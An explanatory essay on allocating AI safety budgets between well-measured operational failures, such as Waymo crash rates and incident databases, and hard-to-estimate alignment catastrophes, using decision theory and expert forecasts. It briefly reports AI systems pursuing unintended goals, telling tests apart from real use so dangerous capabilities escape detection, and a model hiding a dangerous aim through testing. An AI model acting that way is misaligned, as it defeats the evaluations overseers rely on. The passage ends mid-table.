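# Allocating safety effort between well-measured harms and poorly quantified catastrophic risks

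## The decision and the ideas needed to make it

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. The organisations that pay for it must divide limited budgets between very different kinds of problems. Some harms happen every day. Chatbots invent facts, coding assistants write faulty software, and people act on bad advice from both. Companies log these faults and customers complain about them, so after about a year an analyst can estimate how many there were and what they cost. An *operational failure* is a fault of this kind, which recurs in ordinary use often enough for analysts to estimate its rate and cost from records.

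An *alignment failure* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Small ones already occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written for governments, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The fear is that a far more capable system might pursue a mistaken aim in the world at large, where nobody could stop it or undo the damage. Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others find the scenario implausible. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can measure its frequency.

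How should an organisation split its money between the two?

A laboratory that builds AI models has to decide how many of its people fix errors in current products and how many study whether the next model will have the aims its designers intended. It has better information for this decision than anyone else. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how their models did in internal tests, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, much of this information never leaves the company. The laboratory's incentives are less suited to the decision. Customers who get wrong answers complain or leave, whereas most of the people a catastrophe would hurt were never customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose its market to a less careful rival. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so a purely commercial calculation would greatly understate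 the harm a catastrophe would do to the public.

A regulator, such as a government agency with a fixed number of inspectors and testers, answers for harm to everybody. But it sees less than companies do, because it depends heavily on what they choose or have to disclose. It also moves slowly, since major legislation usually takes years while models improve from month to month. A funder, such as a foundation or a research council, can redirect money faster than a regulator or a company and has no product to protect. But independent researchers often lack the computing power and the access to companies' internal models that the work requires, which makes it hard to judge what a grant for alignment research achieves.

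The three would put different numbers into the calculation, but all would have to estimate each kind of loss, adopt a rule for comparing them, decide how to split the effort, and revisit that split later.

### Risk and uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished losses that people can count from losses they can only guess at. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities into three kinds by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer finds the chance that a building will burn down by counting how many similar buildings burned in past years, because nobody can calculate it from first principles. Knight called the third kind estimates, which people make when a case is so unusual that they have no valid way to group it with others and count. His example is a manufacturer deciding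 whether to enlarge a factory.

Knight argued that measurable losses hardly trouble a well-run business. A champagne producer does not know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share does, so the producer includes the loss in the price, like the cost of labour. The owner of a single building cannot average out the chance of fire alone, but can do so by joining an insurance scheme with thousands of other owners. Knight used *risk* for uncertainty that people can measure in this way, and kept the word *uncertainty* for the kind they cannot.

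Operational failures are much like the bottles. If a company has 2,000 incidents a year and they are independent of one another, chance alone will typically move the yearly count by about the square root of 2,000, which is 45 incidents, or a little over 2%. In practice they are not entirely independent, because many applications run on a small number of models. A fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, so one bad update might cause hundreds of incidents in a week. The count therefore varies more than it would if incidents were independent, but it is still useful, since a few years of records will show how large the jumps are.

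There are no alignment catastrophes to count, and years without one are weak evidence of how likely one is. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, 99% if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 90% if it is 1 in 100. Ten such years therefore provide very little evidence about which chance is right, even though the highest of these annual chances is a hundred times the lowest. The calculation also assumes that the annual chance stays the same, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes this fast. To use cases from elsewhere, as an insurer uses fire records from the next town, an analyst must first decide what counts as a similar case, and experts disagree about that.

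People can still say something about the probability. Knight saw "all gradations" between a uniform group of fire hazards and a unique judgement, and doubted that any judgement ever lacks all basis for comparison. He also observed that people attach numbers to their judgements anyway, and that in doing so they both form an estimate and decide how far to trust it. Two laboratory directors may both put the annual chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, one after a long study and the other after a moment's thought. Decision methods differ in large part over whether that difference in confidence should affect what the directors do with the money.

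### Levels of uncertainty

Two categories are rather few for this purpose. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) instead proposed a scale from complete knowledge to total ignorance, where people do not even know that they do not know. Marchau and Walker, in their introduction to a 2019 collection on planning for uncertain futures, number the levels in between. At Level 1, the future is clear enough that nobody measures the uncertainty, as with mail delivery. At Level 2, people can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, as when they choose a supermarket queue. At Level 3, there are a few plausible futures but no probabilities for them, as when a driver leaves an umbrella in the car in case of rain.

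Level 4 is *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Marchau and Walker divide it into Level 4a, where analysts can still describe many plausible futures, and Level 4b, where they know only that they do not know what could happen.

Operational failures belong at Level 2, while a catastrophic alignment failure plausibly belongs at Level 4a. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that no one can rein in AI systems any longer. They trace the disagreement over this risk to different views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. People therefore disagree about the model as well as the number it produces, so collecting more opinions will not settle the disagreement.

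This placement is open to dispute. An analyst who trusts expert judgement enough to write down a single probability has treated the catastrophe as a Level 2 problem. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, suggest a further level for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. An analyst confident only that the annual chance lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 would be facing a problem at that level. The placement matters because it limits the choice of method. Expected value needs one probability and imprecise probability needs a set of them, while info-gap analysis and robust decision making are meant for people who doubt they have either.

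Operational failures don't always stay at Level 2 either. Walker and colleagues point out that a statistical treatment assumes that the model describes the situation reasonably well and that the data come from circumstances like those in which the model will be used. If either assumption fails, deeper kinds of uncertainty dominate. Most forecasting studies for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Marchau and Walker report that twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than forecast. Using an incident log from last year's chatbots to predict failures in this year's autonomous agents could go wrong in the same way.

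### Why waiting is also a choice

Spending on measurable harms and leaving the rest until better data arrive raises a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. A policymaker who acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime.

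The second danger is particularly awkward for alignment failures, because the wait for evidence may have no natural end. Only an actual catastrophe would prove that one is possible. Researchers now have solid real-world evidence of harms such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities they rely on modelling, theory and laboratory studies. Tests before release may not close this gap, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. As Walker and colleagues remark, research will resolve only some of our ignorance, and new findings sometimes increase uncertainty by revealing complications nobody had suspected.

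An organisation keeps spending its budget while it waits for better data. A laboratory that spends nothing on alignment until it has a measured rate of catastrophe is in practice treating the probability as zero, and it has no data to support that figure either. Marchau and Walker note that most long-term decisions involve deep uncertainty, and that decision-makers can choose only whether to take it into account. Replacing that uncertainty with a convenient assumption makes the decision easier now but may have much worse consequences later.

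The dilemma shows only that an organisation cannot avoid taking a position by waiting. It does not show that alignment work deserves the larger share. Moving money away from operational work lets through harm that is close to certain and falls on identifiable people. The warning about acting early also applies to research programmes as well as to laws. A programme that starts before anyone understands the problem well may achieve little and still be hard to close.

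### A running example

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) distinguishes laying out a decision from making it. A decision is usually laid out as a table, with the available actions as rows, the possible states of the world as columns, and the consequence of each action in each state in the cells. Decision theorists tend to start from a finished table. Helgeson argues that much of the applied work on deep uncertainty goes into drawing up the table well, because an action or state left out of it cannot affect the choice.

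In this simple example, a decision-maker has $100 million for one year of safety work and three actions to choose from. Without that work, operational failures would cost $400 million a year, from 2,000 incidents averaging $200,000 each. An alignment catastrophe would cost *L* = $1 trillion and, without the work, has a probability *p* of happening in any one year. All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

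| | Operational spending | Alignment spending | Cut in operational loss | Cut in *p* | Expected loss ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $90 million | $10 million | 60% | 2% | 160 + 0.98*pL* |
| Plan B | $50 million | $50 million | 45% | 10% | 220 + 0.90*pL* |
| Plan C | $10 million | $90 million | 15% | 15% | 340 + 0.85*pL* |

The last column follows from the others in two steps. Plan A removes 60% of the operational loss, which leaves 0.40 × 400 = $160 million. It also lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2%, from *p* to 0.98*p*, and multiplying by the cost *L* gives an expected loss of 0.98*pL*. The remaining operational loss is 0.55 × 400 = $220 million for Plan B and 0.85 × 400 = $340 million for Plan C. The column leaves out the $100 million because every plan spends it.

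Operational work in the example has falling returns. The first $10 million saves $6 per dollar spent, the next $40 million saves $3 per dollar, and the $40 million after that saves $1.50 per dollar. Returns on alignment work don't fall until spending reaches $50 million. Each million dollars up to that point reduces *p* by 0.2% of its original value, and each million after it reduces *p* by about 0.13% of that value.

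The percentages for alignment deserve the most suspicion. An engineer who fixes a fault can compare the number of incidents before and after, but nobody can do that with catastrophes and a research programme. The cuts of 2%, 10% and 15% are therefore as uncertain as *p*, and the work could have no effect at all. *L* is also a stand-in, because human extinction, one of the outcomes that experts discuss, has no agreed price. The formulas use only the product *pL*, so doubling the cost of a catastrophe has the same effect as doubling its probability. If *L* is $1 trillion, *pL* is $100 million when *p* is 1 in 10,000 and $10 billion when *p* is 1 in 100. As the earlier arithmetic showed, ten years without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish between those two probabilities.

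### Terms for comparing the plans

The *expected loss* in the table is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000, a value chosen only because it makes *pL* a round $1,000 million. Plan A then has an expected loss of 160 + 0.98 × 1,000 = $1,140 million. The actual bill would be about $160 million in almost every year and more than $1 trillion in a very rare one. On the same assumption, the expected loss is $1,120 million for Plan B and $1,190 million for Plan C.

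A *future* is a set of values, one for each uncertain quantity. The table's percentages together with *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *L* = $1 trillion make up one future. In another, *p* and *L* are the same but alignment work is only a fifth as effective, so Plan B cuts *p* by 2% and has an expected loss of 220 + 0.98 × 1,000 = $1,200 million.

A plan's *regret* in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan. With the table's percentages and *p* at 1 in 1,000, Plan B has the lowest expected loss, at $1,120 million, and Plan A's regret is 1,140 − 1,120 = $20 million. With the weaker alignment work, Plan A has the lowest expected loss, at $1,156 million, and Plan B's regret is 1,200 − 1,156 = $44 million.

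*Satisficing* means seeking a result that meets a set requirement instead of the best possible result. Helgeson gives the example of planners for Boston's reservoirs who ask under what climate the system would still have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year. A decision-maker with the AI budget might require an expected loss of no more than $1,150 million. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and the table's percentages, Plan A passes with an expected loss of $1,140 million, Plan B also passes, and Plan C fails. If alignment work is a fifth as effective, all three fail. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish a plan that is satisfactory in one future from one that is robustly satisfactory, meaning that it meets the requirement across a suitably wide range of futures. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range should be or who sets the requirement.

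## Estimating the losses from operational failures

The running example assumes 2,000 operational failures a year at an average cost of $200,000. A real organisation has to estimate these figures from its records. It must define what counts as an incident, count the incidents, and find the *exposure*, the amount of use that produced them, such as miles driven, queries answered or patients treated. It must then estimate the average cost of an incident and how much of the total loss another dollar of safety work would prevent.

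All but the last of these steps fit into one formula:

expected loss = (recorded incidents ÷ reporting share ÷ past exposure) × future exposure × average cost

The reporting share is the fraction of incidents that reach the records, and the part in brackets is the rate of incidents per unit of use. Without data on exposure, a rise in incidents could mean either that the product is getting worse or that people are using it more. If customers in the running example use the company's AI 50% more next year, the same rate will produce 3,000 incidents and a loss of $600 million.

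### Driverless cars: crashes and miles

Few AI products have public records of both incidents and exposure, and driverless taxis are probably the best example. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It doesn't require them to report miles driven, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses both sets of records to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

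Most of the work went into defining a crash. Until June 2025 companies had to report even very minor contacts, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study. The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. That left 736 with usable descriptions. Ignoring the cost of the car's sensors, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

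Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Later figures are consistent with this. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that anyone can download. Insurance claims are another way to define an incident. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison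 over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall. Waymo collaborated on that comparison, so it isn't fully independent, but three definitions of an incident are unlikely to all show a large reduction by chance.

None of these figures is in dollars. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, says insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

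The rates are also a poor guide to other places and companies. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes, which are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same test, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

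*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among automated driving systems with the mix among human drivers, so it can include companies that keep their mileage private. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents and used the 828 from 2021 to 2024 for the comparison. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This may help engineers decide where to look, but it cannot provide a crash rate, because a type of crash can become a smaller share of the total while its number grows.

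In Jang's data, the definition of a severe crash can also change the result greatly. If a tow counts as a sign of severity, severe reversing crashes appear to make up about ten times as large a share of the total for driverless cars as for human drivers. But fleet operators tow a car whenever it cannot resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

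### Incident databases: events without exposure

Crash counts leave out other operational failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage, includes reports of Waymo cars that blocked an ambulance in Austin, entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix and drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It also covers many other kinds of AI failure, from invented legal citations to problems with surgical navigation. This breadth makes it useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it is much less useful for estimating how often these failures happen.

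Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which took its numbering to 1,618. Atherton had reported 108 for the three months to the end of January. This 37% increase doesn't show that harm grew, because the count also depends on where editors look and when they process cases. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press, so at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Others are old cases that editors had only just processed, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

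The total is also incomplete. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, that not all of those reach the database, and that part of the rise reflects closer media attention to AI. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that editors keep adding incidents to earlier years. An apparent fall in the latest year may just mean that editors haven't entered its incidents yet.

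Definitions differ even more for AI than for cars. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed about 17,000 events in September 2026, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total. The monitor gathers news articles automatically and counts hazards as well as incidents. One entry is a company's study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation. An analyst who wants only operational failures would have to remove many entries from either list. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, someone caused 51% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database on purpose. Most of these are misuse, such as fraud with faked videos, rather than faults in ordinary use.

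Neither collection includes a measure of exposure. The OECD shows incidents as a share of all news about AI, and that share has fallen. Dividing by news corrects for growing press coverage but not for growing use, because a product can gain millions of users without getting more coverage.

Bengio and colleagues found the same gap in the wider evidence. Criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. A regulator that depends on public sources therefore can't treat every present-day harm as a Level 2 problem with known probabilities. A company is in a better position because it can divide the number of its own incidents by its own usage.

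### Errors that a large count does not remove

Suppose the company in the running example has good usage records and has logged 2,000 independent incidents. In 95% of years the count would fall within about 88 of its long-run average, an error of about 4%, or $18 million. At *p* = 1 in 1,000, that error is too small to affect the choice of plan. Moving from Plan A to Plan B lets through another 15% of the operational loss and reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.08 × 1,000 = $80 million. Plan A is better only if the operational loss exceeds 80 ÷ 0.15 = $533 million, a third more than the estimate from the log.

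Under-reporting could easily be that large. According to an earlier federal study that Teoh and colleagues cite, more than half of American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. AI errors may be even harder to count, since a user who believes an invented fact has no reason to complain. The table shows what happens at *p* = 1 in 1,000 if the company's log contains only half of all incidents.

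| Unreported incidents | Operational loss ($ million) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,140 | **1,120** | 1,190 |
| 2,000 at $50,000 each | 500 | 1,180 | **1,175** | 1,275 |
| 2,000 at $200,000 each | 800 | **1,300** | 1,340 | 1,530 |

If the unreported incidents cost as much as the reported ones, the operational loss is $800 million and Plan A replaces Plan B as the best choice. If they cost a quarter as much, Plan B remains slightly better. The crash figures suggest that minor incidents are more likely to go unreported, so doubling the loss because half the incidents are unreported would often overstate it. The table is also based on the assumption that safety work prevents unreported incidents as effectively as reported ones, which is doubtful when engineers learn what to fix from reports.

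Correcting for under-reporting introduces its own errors. Waymo gives two different figures from the same federal study for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Correcting for the first means multiplying the police count by 2.5, and for the second by 3.3. An AI company could estimate its own reporting rate by having people check a random sample of outputs and calculating what share of the faults they find are already in the log.

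A few very large losses can also make the estimate less accurate. The 4% error applies to the number of incidents and would apply to their total cost only if every incident cost the same. When costs vary, the 95% margin of error in the total is roughly 1.96 × √((1 + *v*²) ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of incidents and *v* is the standard deviation of their cost divided by the average cost. With 2,000 incidents and *v* = 10, the margin is about 44%. The true error may be larger because the largest losses may not have happened yet. A failure that costs $1 billion and occurs once a decade on average adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, but a one-year log has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure.

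Driverless car companies have already had losses of this kind. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither company could have predicted the cost by multiplying its number of crashes by an average repair bill.

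Even 50 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the comparison had about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, so at the human rate Waymo would have expected about 1.1. It had none, but a fleet with the human rate would also have none about a third of the time. Waymo still doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

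### When the model changes

An incident rate describes the system that produced it, so it is a weaker guide to how a changed system will perform. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Pooling makes sense for judging the programme as a whole, but it is less helpful for predicting how the next release will perform. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Better software, a different mix of cities or chance might explain the fall. With 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, which includes no change.

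AI companies that update their models often face the same difficulty. A company with 2,000 incidents a year would expect about 167 in the month after an update, with a 95% margin of error of about ±15%. If the update caused 10% more incidents, the company probably couldn't tell from the first month's count. It could wait for a full year of data, but by then it would probably have replaced the model again.

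An update can also change what people use the system for. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow, so it gives no rate for Chicago winters or motorways. Similarly, a company's older logs would not have given a rate for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. A company can keep using its old failure rate for tasks that have hardly changed, but for new tasks it needs a wider range of estimates and a new count of failures as soon as possible.

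### What the next dollar prevents

A large total loss doesn't by itself justify a large budget, because some of the loss may be very expensive to prevent. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 (88 of about 183) were front-to-rear collisions. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample, 13 of Waymo's 19 crashes of this type were two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind, which Waymo may find hard to prevent. The researchers thought that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of all 64 crashes in the sample.

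Waymo may be able to prevent some of the other 54, since a good driver avoids some crashes that other people start. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had not started the crash with its own system, which avoided 82% of the collisions. Still, each further reduction is likely to take more effort once engineers have dealt with the car's own mistakes.

To estimate what a safety measure achieves, an analyst multiplies the share of the harm it addresses by the fraction of that share it prevents. Waymo gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which prevents about half of rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about a quarter of all crashes, so the measure prevents about an eighth of the total. An analyst could then divide the value of the prevented crashes by the cost of the measure to get its return per dollar. Outsiders cannot do this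 for Waymo because the crash reports contain no figures for safety spending.

In the running example, Plans A and B differ only in where $40 million goes, so the choice between them should depend on what that $40 million saves, not on the average saving from all of Plan A's operational work ($240 million from $90 million, or $2.67 per dollar). The $40 million saves $60 million if spent on operational work, or $1.50 per dollar, and $80 million if spent on alignment work at *p* = 1 in 1,000. If the true operational loss is $800 million and operational work prevents the same share of it, the $60 million saving rises to $120 million, which is why Plan A comes out ahead in the last row of the table.

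A company can measure some of these returns directly by releasing a fix to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing the two groups. With 2,000 incidents a year, each group would have about 1,000, so after a year the company would still struggle to distinguish the effect of a fix that prevents less than about 9% of incidents from chance variation. Counting only the type of fault that the fix targets makes the test much more sensitive, though the company would also need to check that the fix hasn't caused new faults elsewhere.

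## Estimating the chance of an alignment catastrophe without frequency data

No alignment catastrophes have occurred, so an analyst has to estimate *p* from something other than an incident log. Their absence still provides a little information about *p*, and the analyst can calculate how much.

### What a clear record shows

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put capable chatbots into wide use, and no alignment catastrophe has happened. If the annual chance is *p* and the years are independent, the probability of *n* clear years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually quote the largest *p* that would still produce such a record 5% of the time, known as the 95% upper bound:

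upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For four clear years the bound is about 53% a year, and for ten it is about 26%. The record so far therefore rules out little except the view that a catastrophe is more likely than not each year. When *n* is large the bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*, so it would take about 3,000 clear years to show that *p* is below 0.1%.

Those years would also have to be comparable. Counting conversations instead of years makes the record look much longer, but billions of harmless conversations with today's models provide little evidence about a model able to do catastrophic damage.

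An analyst could instead start from a prior belief and update it. Someone who starts by treating every annual probability of catastrophe from 0 to 100% as equally plausible will, after *n* years without a catastrophe, estimate the chance of one in the next year as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 17% after four years. Someone who starts at 0.1%, and holds that view as firmly as if it came from 1,000 years of records, will estimate 0.0996% after the same four years. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from their priors.

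### Asking experts

Most published probabilities of an alignment catastrophe come from asking people. In a formal *expert elicitation*, an analyst defines the event and the time period, chooses the experts, asks each for a probability and the reasons for it, and combines the answers. The Delphi method adds rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The researchers sorted AI risks into 24 types, and the experts rated only the types they knew about. For each type, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected by 2030. They did this once assuming that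 nobody adds new AI safeguards, and again assuming that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts.

Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For misalignment, which the study defines as AI acting against human goals or values, it was about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them.

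If the chance is the same every year, a five-year probability *P* is equivalent to 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/5) a year, so 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year. The misalignment figures become 3.7% a year without new safeguards and 1.9% with them.

These figures need adjusting before they can serve as estimates of *p*, because the study's loss threshold is only a tenth of *L*, the $1 trillion loss in the running example. The adjustment depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, 3.7% becomes about 0.4%. If it is a third as likely, 3.7% becomes about 1.2%, and if it is a hundredth as likely, about 0.04%. Nobody has the data to choose between these. The study's thresholds also don't match each other very well. Treating 1 million deaths as equal to $100 billion values a life at $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge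 that their different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

The figures may be too high, partly because they are averages, which a minority of high answers can pull up. If four-fifths of a panel answered 1% and the rest answered 81%, the average would be 17% but the median, or middle answer, would be 1%. The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, and misalignment was among the more disputed risks.

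The question's format may also have raised the estimates. Respondents had to spread 100 points over five boxes and may have been reluctant to leave one empty, and a few points in the last box were enough to produce a 5% chance of catastrophe. Even with safeguards, all 24 risks received at least that much, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. The respondents were specialists in AI risk, without a tested record as forecasters.

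The experts in the study also expected practical safeguards to cut the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by almost half, whereas Plan C, the most generous to alignment work, cuts it by 15%. But the experts were considering efforts by companies and governments everywhere, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask them which measures would work or what they would cost.

### Forecasting panels and individual estimates

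The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives its results from May and June 2026. One question concerned a much larger event than the Delphi study's, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% if it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

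The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' overall figure at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It also introduces forecasts by four leading AI models, whose median in September was 0.01% for the next 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The models' forecasts imply that the annual chance will rise, so using a single *p* for every year is a simplification.

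AI models now have a good forecasting record, and one matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less conventional questions. A forecast for 2050 is among the least conventional, since nobody can score it in time to use the result. The models have probably also read the human forecasts, so any agreement between the two would be weak confirmation.

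Some researchers give far higher figures. Irving (2026), in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade, as quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Harford is sceptical of such numbers, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

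| Estimate | Event | Stated probability | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, no new safeguards | Misaligned AI causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm | About 17% in five years | 3.7% |
| Saeri and colleagues, with safeguards | Same | 9% in five years | 1.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die | 0.3% by 2030 | 0.07% |
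| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models | Same | 0.47% by 2030 | 0.1% |
| Hubinger, quoted by Harford | AI kills everyone | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |
| Irving | AI kills everyone | About 50%, no date | 6.7% if spread over 10 years, 1.4% over 50 |

Much of the gap between the Delphi study and the institute's panel comes from the size of the event each considered. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031, roughly fifty times the panel's figure for the larger catastrophe.

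Size can't be the whole explanation, however. The 16% covers every way AI might cause the event and requires only 50 deaths, while the Delphi experts gave about the same probability to misalignment alone with a threshold of a million. Their question was somewhat broader in one way, because it covered harm over five years, which can build up gradually. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. That pattern doesn't always hold, since the institute's superforecasters gave the $100 billion event a 70% chance, more than its experts did.

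The risk estimate also depends heavily on how fast AI is expected to progress. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only two possibilities, and medians could be combined like averages, the experts' 0.3% would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress. Raising that chance to 60% would double the risk to about 0.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. This is a good reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, but it doesn't show that anyone has misjudged how dangerous rapid progress would be.

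People's estimates can differ more than a hundredfold even when they answer the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

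Irving doesn't claim precision for the 50%, and offers it partly to convey that basic questions about AI safety remain unresolved. Uncertainty about those questions doesn't by itself imply a 50% chance of catastrophe. An analyst also has to specify how the answers combine to produce one. Suppose there are three unresolved questions, each with an independent 50% chance of turning out badly. If a catastrophe requires all three to turn out badly, its probability is 12.5%. If one bad answer is enough, the probability is 87.5%.

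### Event trees

An event tree estimates the chance of a disaster by setting out the steps that lead to it from a first fault and giving each step a probability. It is a standard tool of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear plants. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this approach for AI because current assessments often rely on selective testing and make no serious attempt to cover the possible pathways to harm.

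A very simple tree for the running example might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Step, in any one year | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| A developer trains a highly capable model with a dangerous aim | 20% |
| Tests fail to reveal the aim | 50% |
| The model acts on it where it could cause a catastrophe | 10% |
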